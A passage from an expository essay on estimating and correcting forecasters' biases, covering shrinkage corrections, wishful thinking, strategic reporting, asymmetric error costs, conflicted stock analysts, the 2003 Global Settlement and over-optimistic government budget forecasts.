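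The obvious correction is to subtract the group's average error on past questions. With few questions, this can do harm. Suppose the outsiders in the example, who have no constant bias, have answered four questions. Their average error will differ from zero by luck, and subtracting it would raise their expected mean squared error from 9 to 11.25. It is safer to subtract only part of the average error, as the multilevel model does for individual forecasters:

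correction = average past error × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's average error, including the effect of common shocks, and τ is the standard deviation of constant biases across similar groups. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If τ is one year and the questions are independent, the shares to subtract are as follows.

| Past questions | Errors vary by 1 year (insiders) | Errors vary by 3 years (outsiders) |
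|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 25 | 96% | 74% |

After four questions with an average error of two years, the reader would add 1.6 years to the insiders' dates. Choosing τ requires judgment if there are no similar groups to learn from, but the choice matters less as questions accumulate. An analyst using the BIN model can be similarly cautious by starting from the assumption that biases near zero are more likely. When Satopää and colleagues re-estimated their results with informative starting assumptions, little changed, because they had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison.

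Probabilities need a different scale, because subtracting 15 points from a forecast of 5 percent would give a negative number. In the BIN model, the analyst converts the probability into Z, subtracts the bias and converts the result back. Removing the untrained individuals' bias of 0.36 turns a forecast of 40 percent into 25 percent, and one of 5 percent into 2 percent. For dates, the analyst should correct the logarithm of the waiting time if the waits are long and skewed.

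The next step is to test the constant on questions that were not used to estimate it. The analyst can estimate it from the earlier half of the record, use it to correct the forecasts in the later half, and check whether their mean squared error falls. A random split would be a mistake, because both halves would then come from the same years and the test could not reveal a bias that had changed over time.

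### When the constant moves

The main objection to correcting a group's forecasts is that its bias may change with conditions or incentives. In the Tokyo survey, the panel's one-month forecasts at first underestimated the yen's rise and later overestimated it. Correcting for the first error would have increased the second from 1.2 to 2.0 percent.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that the Fed staff's inflation forecasts from 1980 to 2019 also had biases that lasted for long periods but changed sign. The average error over the whole record could therefore be close to zero even though the forecasts were biased for years at a time. The paper also gives a reason to be careful about calling these errors bias. The committee uses the forecasts to set interest rates, so if a forecast of high inflation leads it to raise rates and inflation then falls, the forecast will look too high because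 the committee acted on it.

Some biases change with conditions in a predictable way. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites a finding that the European Central Bank's forecasts are too high when inflation is below its target and too low when it is above. An analyst who estimated a constant bias while inflation was below target would keep lowering the bank's forecasts after inflation rose above it, when they were already too low. The analyst should instead model how the bias changes with inflation relative to the target.

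If the changes are unpredictable, old errors become less useful. Suppose the insiders' constant bias moves by a random amount between one milestone and the next, with a standard deviation ω, and their errors vary around it with a standard deviation σ. The average of the last T errors then estimates the next constant with a variance of

σ²/T + ω² × (T + 1)(2T + 1) / (6T)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. If σ is one year and ω is half a year, an estimate from the last four errors is typically off by 0.85 years. An estimate from the last 25 is typically off by 1.5 years, because most of those errors come from a time when the bias was different. A known change in incentives is a reason to discard older errors. For OpenAI and Microsoft, that would apply to forecasts made before April 2026, when OpenAI's payments stopped depending on the arrival of AGI.

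Differences between forecasters may last longer than the errors they share. Many of the Tokyo firms kept differing from the panel over eleven years, even though the panel's own error changed direction. A reader can correct a firm's forecasts for such a lasting difference, but they will still contain whatever error the whole panel makes.

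## Wishful belief, strategic reporting and unequal costs of error

A reader can correct a group's constant bias without knowing its cause, but the cause determines when the correction will stop working. Growers who forecast a high wheat price because they hope for one will also do so in private, while those who do it to impress buyers will stop when no buyer is listening. A miller's purchasing manager who forecasts high to avoid overspending will forecast lower once the company cares equally about underspending. All of them may report the same number, so a record of forecasts and outcomes usually isn't enough to identify the cause.

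### Farmers and bakers in the laboratory

People choose their jobs, so a survey cannot easily show whether an interest changed anyone's beliefs. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 145 Oxford students the interests of either farmers or bakers. He showed each student 12 charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and asked them to predict the price on day 100 for each chart. Prices were always between £4,000 and £16,000.

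A farmer's earnings rose with the final price and a baker's fell with it, in most sessions by £1 of real money for every £1,000. Students could also earn up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session, for an accurate prediction. Their predictions could not affect the price and nobody else acted on them, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. A cautious student even had a reason to predict an unfavourable price, because a farmer who predicted a low price would earn the accuracy bonus when the profit was poor.

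The farmers' predictions were £452 higher than the bakers' on average, with a standard error of £123. That gap is just under 4 percent of the range of possible prices. These figures leave out 13 students who admitted deliberately shading their answers. Including them reduces the gap to £390, as one would expect if some were hedging. Both groups saw the same charts and were randomly assigned their roles, so neither private information nor selection can explain the gap.

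Larger accuracy payments did not make the gap smaller.

| Largest accuracy bonus | Farmers' predictions minus bakers' | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £164 |
| £2 | £569 | £328 |
| £5 | £645 | £210 |

The apparent increase could easily be chance. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that people weigh the pleasure of optimism against its cost. Brunnermeier and Parker built a well-known model on that view, from which Mayraz derived

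bias = [η / (1 − η)] × κσ² / α

Here η is the weight a person puts on pleasant anticipation, κ is how much the payoff changes with the price, σ² is the variance of the person's uncertainty about the price, and α is the scale of the accuracy bonus. A bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. The data reject this prediction at the 5 percent level.

Mayraz's own model has no such weighing. The payoff distorts the belief directly:

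q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

In this formula, p(s) is the probability that the person would give to outcome s with nothing at stake, f(s) is the payoff in that outcome, ψ measures the person's optimism and q(s) is the resulting belief. Suppose a grower with nothing at stake would put the chance of a high price at 50 percent, and ψ times the difference in payoff between a high and a low price is 0.2. His stake in the price multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or 1.22, which raises his estimate to 55 percent. If he had started at 99 percent because of the evidence, his estimate would rise only to 99.2 percent. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve with variance σ² and the payoff rises by κ for each unit of price, the whole curve shifts by ψκσ², regardless of the accuracy bonus.

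Both models imply that the bias grows with uncertainty, and it did. The gap was £635 on the six charts the students were least confident about and £269 on the other six. Mayraz also considered whether students thought the task was hopeless and just named a price they would like. If so, the least confident students should have had the largest bias, but the gap was £276 among them and £628 among the more confident ones. That difference is suggestive at best, since it is not significant at the 5 percent level.

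Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found the effect again in four experiments with 1,116 participants. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They identified those patterns less accurately, especially when the image was ambiguous. Higher payments for accuracy reduced the bias only when accuracy depended on effort. This may explain why Mayraz's bonuses had no effect, since studying a chart more closely reveals little about a future price. Paying for accuracy may also fail to reduce bias in forecasts of distant events, for the same reason.

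Other experiments have found no wishful thinking. Bar-Hillel and Budescu argued in 1995 that early studies had shown only wishful betting, in which people stake more on outcomes they want without rating them as more likely. In an experiment Barron published in 2020, people with only money at stake learned about equally well from good and bad news. His participants knew how reliable each piece of news was, so they had less room for interpretation than people reading a price chart.

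Mayraz describes bargaining experiments in which people playing a plaintiff predicted larger court awards than people playing the defendant, possibly because each side had concentrated on its own arguments. He designed his charts to rule this out, but working life gives people many chances to do it. A grower who has spent 20 years reading the growers' trade press may therefore have a larger bias than a student who played a farmer for an hour.

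### Reporting something other than the belief

Suppose a growers' association expects a price of m dollars. Each extra dollar in its published forecast gains it w, perhaps through better contracts, and it loses c times the squared error, perhaps through damage to its reputation. It does best by reporting

F = m + w / 2c

If w is 12 times c, the association reports six dollars more than it believes. Doubling the penalty for error halves the exaggeration. Unlike in either model of wishful thinking, the exaggeration in this formula does not depend on how uncertain the price is. In practice, though, readers may forgive a large error more easily when the price was hard to predict.

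Forecasters who want publicity have a different incentive. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that all forecasters have the same information and know what the others are predicting. Employers pay them for accuracy and for publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right and which forecasters with the same prediction must share. Apart from a constant, the expected pay for forecasting x is

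−s(x − μ)² + bP × f(x) / n(x)

where μ is the mean of the outcome, f(x) is the chance that x happens, n(x) is the number of people forecasting it, P is the value of the publicity, and s and b are the rewards for accuracy and publicity.

Suppose everyone agrees that economic growth will be 1, 2 or 3 percent, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 percent. If all 40 forecasters say 2 percent, each can expect one eightieth of P. A forecaster who switches to 1 percent would have the publicity alone a quarter of the time, which is worth 20 times as much. If only publicity matters, forecasters keep moving until ten of them predict 1 percent, 20 predict 2 percent and ten predict 3 percent. The spread of the forecasts then matches the spread of possible outcomes, although nobody disagrees about anything. If b is 1 and a forecast one point from the center costs P/30 in pay for accuracy, only five go to each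 side and 30 stay in the middle. In general,

n(x) = P × f(x) / (K + r(x − μ)²)

where r is s/b, and K is whatever constant makes the numbers add up to the total number of forecasters.

The average forecast in the example remains 2 percent. If the possible outcomes are symmetric, competition for publicity produces extreme forecasts on both sides but does not bias the average, so it cannot by itself explain a group like the Japanese exporters. In the version that Laster and colleagues published in 1999, publicity is valuable because occasional users of forecasts go to whoever did best in the previous period, while regular users monitor accuracy closely.

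Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth in the coming year, which 129 firms gave to the Blue Chip survey over 20 years. The researchers expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay close to the average forecast, and independent consultants, who need to attract clients, to move away from it.

| Employer | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points |
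|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

Employer type explained 10 percent of the variation in these distances, but less than 1 percent when deviations above and below the consensus could cancel out. Laster and colleagues therefore found little sign of the wishful expectations that Ito had reported. They point out that their data had no equivalent of exporters and importers, because hardly any firm gains from weak growth.

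They also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", their name for one way publicity could create a constant bias. Journalists who want a range of views may keep looking up the same pessimist in their card index, or Rolodex, whether that person's forecasts are right or wrong. A forecaster in that role would lean the same way every year.

### Named economists in the *Wall Street Journal*

The *Wall Street Journal* prints its economists' names and employers beside their forecasts, so its survey is a good place to look for publicity-seeking. Mitchell and Pearce found that economists whose firms were named after them made interest rate forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of comparable economists, and exchange rate forecasts about 1.7 yen further from the average. Bank economists' forecasts were closer to the average.

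This fits the publicity model, but it also fits the idea that people with unusual opinions start their own firms. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's personal tendency to deviate, the differences between types of employer were no longer significant. Economists rarely moved from one type to another, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the person from the effect of the job.

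Independent forecasters predicted long-term bond rates about 0.24 percentage points lower than bank economists did, and securities firms about 0.12 points lower. A securities firm may well gain when rates fall, because the bonds it holds or sells become more valuable. But independent forecasters have no such obvious stake, and their forecasts differed from the bank economists' by twice as much. Someone who had compared only banks and securities firms might have reported the gap as optimism that served the firms' interests.

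An individual economist's bias could be much larger than the panel's. A. Gary Shilling, whose firm bears his name, forecast a bond rate about half a percentage point too low on average over 38 surveys, while the panel's average forecast was slightly too high. The Rolodex hypothesis could explain this record, but so could a sincere and stubborn view of the economy.

### Staying close to the crowd

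Concern for reputation can also make forecasts more alike. In the standard account, from Scharfstein and Stein (1990), employers cannot observe a forecaster's ability directly. Good forecasters tend to notice the same evidence, so employers take agreement with others as a sign of competence. They are also more likely to attribute an error to bad luck rather than lack of skill if everybody else made it too.

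A simple version adds a penalty for distance from the consensus to the penalty for error. If the new penalty has λ times the weight of the old one, the best report is

F = (own belief + λ × consensus) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a grower whose belief is six dollars above the consensus reports three dollars above it. A forecaster who gains from standing out has a negative λ, and with λ at −1/3 the same grower reports nine dollars above the consensus. Lamont, whose model Mitchell and Pearce used, allowed for either sign and used the data to determine which applied.

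Outcomes help distinguish herding from exaggeration. Forecasters who herd stay too close to the consensus, so the outcome tends to lie beyond their forecast, while those who exaggerate their differences move too far. In a study of US Treasury bill forecasts that Laster and colleagues describe, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that moving ten hundredths of a point away from the previous month's consensus added between 5.6 and 7.9 hundredths to the error in that direction. More than half of the typical deviation was therefore a mistake. This is the opposite of herding, but either overconfidence or a wish for attention would produce it. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* similarly finds that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much, while the average forecast is revised too little.

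The evidence on experience is contradictory. Lamont found that forecasters in a *Business Week* survey moved away from the consensus as they grew older. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey, forecasters' interest-rate predictions moved toward the consensus, but only by about 0.04 percentage points over ten years.

How herding affects a comparison of groups depends on whose opinion the forecasters care about. If growers and millers both want to be close to the whole panel's average, herding shrinks the gap between the two groups and hides part of their disagreement. If growers mostly care what other growers think, herding shrinks the differences among growers and leaves the gap intact, so the gap looks more certain than it should.

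### When one kind of error costs more

A forecaster with accurate beliefs and no audience may still choose a biased forecast. For the miller's purchasing manager, a forecast that is too low costs more than one that is too high. Economists often describe such costs with the linex function, which is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. If Y is the price and F is the forecast, the cost is

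e^(a(Y − F)) − a(Y − F) − 1

When *a* is 0.06, a price $10 above the forecast is about one and a half times as costly as one $10 below it. For errors of $20, it is more than twice as costly.

Suppose the manager's uncertainty about the price follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The average of the exponential term is then e^(a(μ − F) + a²σ²/2), so the expected cost is

e^(a(μ − F) + a²σ²/2) − a(μ − F) − 1

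Its derivative with respect to F is a − a × e^(a(μ − F) + a²σ²/2). This is zero when the exponent is zero, which gives the best forecast:

F = μ + aσ²/2

If the standard deviation is $10, the manager should forecast $3 above the price he expects, which matches the millers' average error in the invented wheat panel. If it is $20, he should forecast $12 above. Uncertainty usually grows with the forecast horizon, so this bias should also grow with the horizon.

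Wishful thinking in Mayraz's model also grows in proportion to the variance, so a bias that increases with the horizon does not distinguish between the two explanations. Neither fits the exporters' bias very well. If the yen's monthly surprises were independent and equally large, the variance would be three times as large at three months as at one month, and six times as large at six months. Under either explanation, a bias of 0.645 points at one month should then have grown to 1.9 points at three months and 3.9 at six, but it was 1.3 and 1.8. The exporters' bias grew more like the standard deviation, which would happen if costs rose in proportion to the size of the error, at different rates for forecasts that are too high and too low.

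Elliott and colleagues developed a test that estimates the asymmetry instead of assuming it. In one version, a forecast that is too low costs α times the squared error and a forecast that is too high costs 1 − α times. A rational forecaster chooses the figure at which

α × average undershoot = (1 − α) × average overshoot

In the wheat table, the millers' forecasts were too high by 6, 1 and 8 dollars and too low by 3. The overshoots add up to 15 dollars, so α is 15/(15 + 3), or 0.83. The millers would be rational if forecasting too low cost them five times as much as forecasting too high. The growers were too high on all four dates, so they would be rational only if forecasting too high cost them nothing.

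Some value of α can explain almost any average error, so the test also requires the same α to hold across dates on which forecasters had different information, such as those after a rise in the price and those after a fall. If the errors imply an α of 0.83 after a rise and 0.4 after a fall, no fixed asymmetry can make the forecasts rational. However, growers with a constant wishful bias may pass the test, because their errors can look the same after a rise as after a fall.

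Asking forecasters for probabilities can help distinguish sincere forecasts from shaded ones. The purchasing manager whose beliefs about the price have a standard deviation of ten dollars sees a 62 percent chance of a price below his own forecast. A grower who sincerely believes his high forecast would put the chance of a price below it at 50 percent. A survey that collects only one number from each forecaster cannot reveal this difference, even after the outcomes are known.

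### Evidence from outside the forecasts

The table shows what a researcher would expect to see under each mechanism if they could change the conditions of a survey or look at what forecasters do elsewhere.

| | Motivated belief | Strategic reporting | Unequal costs of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers become anonymous | Bias stays | Bias shrinks if the forecaster wanted personal credit | Bias shrinks if an employer was punishing one kind of error |
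| Payment for accuracy rises | Little change, unless effort improves accuracy | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks if the payment treats both kinds of error alike |
| Uncertainty grows | Bias grows | Bias need not grow | Bias grows |
| Forecaster's own money | Follows the reported forecast | Follows a different, private forecast | Follows the whole range of expected outcomes |

Anonymity removes an individual's reward for strategic reporting, but a group may still benefit from it. Exporters in the Tokyo survey, for example, might have hoped to influence the published average. An economist who has already published a forecast will probably also give it to an anonymous survey, to save work or to avoid contradicting it. Mitchell and Pearce report that forecasters' distance from the consensus on unemployment still differed by industry in the Livingston survey, whose data do not name the respondents.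 Publicity from the survey itself is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of such differences.

Paying for accuracy works as a test only if the payment is large compared with the motive. In the growers' association example, a payment that raises c by 1 percent reduces the exaggeration by about 1 percent, which is too little for any survey to detect. If a large payment removes a bias, the respondents may have been exaggerating, or they may have been wishful thinkers who had not made much effort.

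Forecasters' own financial decisions involve larger sums and have already been made. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses such decisions to test a common suspicion about the managers who helped turn American mortgages into securities before the financial crisis. Many people suspected that these managers knew a crash was coming and kept selling because their bonuses depended on it. House prices in 20 large cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. A manager who foresaw this would have sold a house in time or at least avoided buying another.

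Cheng and colleagues took the names of mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their homes through public records. They compared these managers with two groups unlikely to have inside knowledge of housing. One was a group of analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms, so they probably received similar bonuses. The other was a random sample of lawyers who did not specialize in property.

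Between 2004 and 2006 the securitisation managers increased their exposure to housing, often by buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one, and they did not sell before the crash. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either comparison group. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis did particularly badly themselves. Because their jobs already depended on the housing market, cautious managers had more reason than lawyers to keep their other money out of it.

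This is strong evidence that the typical manager did not privately expect a crash, but weaker evidence about any one person. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether managers had protected themselves by betting against housing shares. Because people buy houses to live in as well as to make money, the researchers tried to separate the two motives by concentrating on second homes and moves to larger ones, and they found little evidence that the managers had bought cautiously relative to their incomes. The managers' own houses were also not in the subprime market, where the worst loans were. And a sincere forecast can be wrong without being wishful, because someone who used all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble.

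Unlike Mayraz's farmers and bakers, these managers were not assigned to their roles at random. People who were already optimistic about house prices may have been more willing to work in securitisation. The purchases are therefore better evidence that the managers' optimism was sincere than that their jobs had produced it.

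## Stock analysts, budget offices and technology specialists

Judging by their houses, the mortgage managers' optimism seemed sincere, but nobody could observe the same manager with and without a stake in the market. Stock analysts at investment banks come closer to allowing that comparison, because each analyst publishes earnings forecasts and ratings such as "buy", "hold" and "sell" for several companies, and only some of those companies pay the analyst's bank to sell their shares. Researchers can later use share prices to judge how good the advice was.

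### Recommending a client's shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), a bank called the lead underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The bank's analyst can then recommend the shares to investors. In the 1990s, analysts had a clear interest in doing so. Michaely and Womack report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn two to four times the bonuses of those who did not. They also quote a Morgan Stanley memo proposing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

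An analyst whose firm underwrote a company's shares may recommend them to promote a client, or because the firm examined the company closely and the analyst knows more than others do. Later share prices can show which explanation is right. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommend should outperform those that other analysts recommend if the underwriters' analysts know more, and do worse if they are promoting clients.

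Michaely and Womack studied 391 IPOs from 1990 and 1991. They found 214 buy recommendations made in the first year after each company went public, 112 of them by the lead underwriter's analyst. The table shows the average return on the recommended shares minus the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
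| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months from it | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| One year from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18.4 percentage points, in the direction a conflict of interest would produce. The evidence is weaker than the t-statistic of 2.29 suggests, because the calculation treats the recommendations as independent when they all come from the same two years. Adjusting for company size, timing and industry reduces the gap to 15.5 points.

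To test whether the banks that did the most underwriting just had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared how each bank's recommended shares performed for its underwriting clients and for other companies. At 12 of the 14 banks, the other companies' shares did better. If clients and non-clients were equally likely to come out ahead, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 150. The difference therefore comes from the banks' relationships with the companies, not from their general skill.

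### How choosing an underwriter can create a bias

That relationship could produce the same pattern even if every analyst were honest. Suppose five banks value a company whose shares are worth 20 dollars. Each valuation contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of two dollars, and the company hires the bank with the highest valuation. The winning valuation will average 22.33 dollars and the other four 19.42, so the hired bank's analyst can recommend the shares in good faith on the basis of a valuation that is usually too high.

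If the banks win equally often, each bank's valuations are right on average across all the companies it looks at, but they are more than two dollars too high for its own clients and slightly too low for other banks' clients. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is a form of selection, even though nobody has joined a group because of their views, and comparing each bank with itself would not rule it out. A bank could remove the error by lowering its valuation after winning, but only if it realized why it had won.

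Analysts may also be sincerely attached to the shares their firms sold. An analyst who helped sell shares at 18 dollars may think them a bargain at 14, which would explain why underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling. Michaely and Womack could not rule out these explanations with share prices, so they asked 26 finance professionals to choose between the winner's curse and a deliberate favor to clients. All 13 investment managers and ten of the 13 investment bankers chose the deliberate favor. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they went against the bankers' own interests. Still, the survey collected opinions about a summary of the results, which are not evidence of what the analysts believed.

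Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied companies already on the stock market that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. For each company, they compared the last report by the lead underwriter's analyst before the sale with one issued at about the same time by an analyst whose bank had no underwriting relationship with the company. Ratings run from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "strong sell".

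| | Underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Average rating | 1.74 | 2.10 |

Underwriters' analysts and other analysts made practically the same earnings forecasts, slightly different growth forecasts, and very different ratings. Underwriters' analysts issued a "sell" or "strong sell" in fewer than 1 percent of cases, compared with almost 6 percent for the others. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year or two, but a rating usually comes with no date or expected return. The gap was therefore widest where exaggeration would be hardest to prove. That fits strategic reporting, but the same pattern could also arise if companies that pick an underwriter for a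 high valuation care more about the analyst's long-term view than about next year's earnings.

Timing doesn't settle the matter either. About three years before the sale, analysts at the banks that would later underwrite it already gave ratings 0.2 better than other analysts did. The gap reached 0.5 in the year before the sale, stayed there for six months after it, and fell back to about 0.2 within another year. Analysts trying to win the company's business would produce this pattern, but so would honest analysts whose enthusiasm peaked when the company was choosing a bank.

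### When the client's shares do no worse

Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in later returns. In the first year after the sale, shares rated "strong buy" by the underwriter's analyst returned half a percentage point less than shares given the same rating by other analysts. The standard error was about 1.9 points, so the true gap could be as large as four points but is very unlikely to be the 18 points that Michaely and Womack found.

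The two studies followed shares over different periods. Michaely and Womack followed them for a full year, whatever the analyst said later. Lin and McNichols followed them only until the analyst changed the rating or stopped covering the company, and the typical rating lasted 176 trading days. Lin and McNichols also studied established companies, which have a longer public record than newly listed ones. An underwriter's analyst may be less able to exaggerate when investors already know the company well.

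Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, counted every kind of investment banking business, including merger advice, and considered potential clients as well as current ones. They found that ratings rose with the size of the conflict, but the shares' performance over the following year was unrelated to it. Together with the results for established companies, this suggests that conflicted analysts give higher ratings but following their advice is not always costly. The analysts' extra knowledge could offset some of their bias, as the engineers' knowledge did in the earlier example.

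Investors may also correct for the bias themselves. When an unaffiliated analyst issued a "hold" in the first year after a share sale, the share price fell 0.7 percent over three days relative to similar companies. It fell a further 2.2 percentage points when the "hold" came from the underwriter's analyst, evidently because investors suspected that the analyst meant "sell". If the winner's curse were the whole explanation, investors should also have discounted "buy" ratings from underwriters' analysts, but in this sample they responded to those ratings about as strongly as to other analysts' "buy" ratings. Lin and McNichols concluded that underwriters' analysts avoid the word "sell" to keep their clients happy.

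### Two messages from one analyst

Comparing an analyst's ratings with the same analyst's earnings forecasts is another way to separate sincere optimism from strategic reporting. An analyst who truly expects a company to do well should be optimistic in both. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, used this idea to look for analysts who were too positive in their ratings but not in their earnings forecasts.

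This combination makes sense if ratings and forecasts have different audiences. Small investors tend to take ratings literally, while professional investors pay more attention to the forecasts. Company managers like a "buy" rating but may not want a high earnings forecast, because they would rather beat the forecast than miss it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this distortion was common and related to analysts' incentives, including whether their bank had underwritten the company's shares.

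This is stronger evidence against sincere optimism than high ratings alone, and the winner's curse does not easily explain it. But a rating is not an earnings forecast, so an analyst may honestly expect a company to have a dull year and still think its shares are too cheap, because the market expects something worse or because the profits will come later. That could explain individual cases, but not why the combination would be more common when the analyst has a conflict of interest.

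How quickly analysts change their ratings is also informative. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, found that underwriters' analysts were slower than unaffiliated analysts to downgrade companies, and quicker to upgrade them from "hold". The winner's curse can explain why an analyst starts out too positive, but not why the analyst is reluctant to act on later bad news. However, an analyst who had become attached to the company might be just as slow to downgrade it as one protecting a client.

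### Changing the incentive in 2003

After internet shares collapsed, state and federal investigators found that banks had often tied analysts' pay to their willingness to play down risks while recommending clients' shares, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* recounts. The resulting Global Settlement of 2003 penalized 12 large banks and barred them from tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue. New rules for the whole industry came in at about the same time, so researchers could compare the 12 banks, which faced both the settlement and the rules, with other banks that faced only the rules.

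*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study of both groups from 1998 to 2009 by Stephannie Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They measured how far each rating was from the median rating of all analysts covering the same share. Like Ito's subtraction of the panel's average, this removes the effect of anything that made all analysts more optimistic in a particular year.

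Before the settlement, analysts at both the 12 penalized banks and the other banks favored clients. Afterwards, the bias at the penalized banks fell by as much as 81 percent and had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks it remained strong despite the new industry rules, and analysts still gave clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones.

Companies could choose enthusiastic underwriters from either group, so the winner's curse alone does not explain why the bias fell so much more in one of them. But the settlement may have weakened the winner's curse too. It aimed to separate research from investment banking, which should have made it harder for companies to choose a bank for its analyst's opinion. The penalized banks were also under more public scrutiny than the others, so the change in pay may not explain the whole drop in their bias.

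Some of the bias also persisted after the incentive changed. At the penalized banks, it came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while newly hired analysts showed none. If those longer-serving analysts had been exaggerating only for money, they should have stopped when the incentive changed. Their continued bias looks more like habit or sincere belief, perhaps encouraged by the old incentives. At the other banks, both groups of analysts favored clients.

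Some of the improvement may have come from analysts leaving. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact on the Capital Markets*, a 2016 doctoral dissertation, reports that the ban on tying pay to banking revenue caused many of the best-known analysts to leave the banks' research departments.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that positive ratings became rarer and more informative after the reforms, and that many brokers replaced their five ratings with three. Removing a scale's extremes can shrink the gap between two groups even if nobody's opinion changes, but Larocque reports that this does not explain the difference between the penalized banks and the others.

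A recommendation can still have value when the analyst has a stake in the company. Since the settlement, many analysts have named a "top pick" from among the shares they rate as buys. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that the companies picked were more likely than other buy-rated companies to be clients of the analyst's bank, but were also better investments. The bad top picks were more likely than the good ones to reflect the analyst's strategic aims.

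### Governments forecasting their own budgets

A finance ministry that predicts strong growth can promise new spending without predicting a larger deficit. It therefore benefits immediately, whether or not the growth occurs. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts from 33 countries with the actual outcomes. The table shows the average amount by which the forecasts were too high.

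| Years ahead | Economic growth, percentage points | Budget balance, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The bias was larger at longer forecast horizons and during booms. Governments apparently expected good times to continue, which would have reduced the pressure on them to save money. But neither pattern requires a political motive, because any forecaster who extrapolates from recent growth will be too optimistic at the end of a boom.

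Rare recessions also make honest forecasts look biased. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent in five years out of six and shrinks by 3 percent in the sixth. Average growth is 2 percent, so a forecaster who always predicts the most likely figure, 3 percent, will be one percentage point too high on average. A sample of 33 countries does not solve this problem if one global recession hits most of them together.

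A better test is whether the bias changes with the government's incentives. Countries that use the euro have agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and Frankel found that their forecasts were even more optimistic than those of other countries. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that the bias was especially large when a government was already over the limit. Such governments predicted a rapid improvement that didn't come. An unexpected recession can make any country's forecast too optimistic, but it is less clear why it would do so mainly for governments over the limit.

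The optimism may still have an innocent explanation. A government over the limit has to present a plan for getting back under it, and its official forecast assumes that the plan will work. Officials may sincerely expect that, or they may be presenting a target as a forecast. Private forecasters do not have to make this assumption, so they are a useful comparison. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016), Frankel and Schreger found that private forecasts were less optimistic about budget deficits than the governments' own.

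Some countries assign forecasts to people outside the government. Since the early 2000s, Chile has asked independent panels of experts to estimate the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, an important source of government revenue. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one country, and the price of copper rose sharply in the middle of that decade. Revenue forecasts made before the rise could easily have been too low even without expert panels.

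Frankel and Schreger found a smaller bias in euro countries where an independent institution provided budget forecasts. But countries that create such institutions may already be more careful with their budgets, so the institutions may not be the only cause of the smaller bias.

An independent forecaster lacks the government's motive for optimism but can still have a mistaken view of the economy. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility took over the official forecasts from the finance ministry in 2010. For years it predicted that productivity growth would recover and was too optimistic, until it cut its assumption substantially in 2017. Someone looking only at the average error might have blamed political pressure, even though the office was set up to avoid it.

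### Specialists forecasting their own technology

Energy companies also have an interest in forecasts, but their employees are not always more optimistic than outside experts. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which American and European specialists estimated what nuclear plants would cost in 2030. After adjusting for differences between the surveys and respondents, it found that industry experts expected costs 32 percent higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14 percent higher than academics did.

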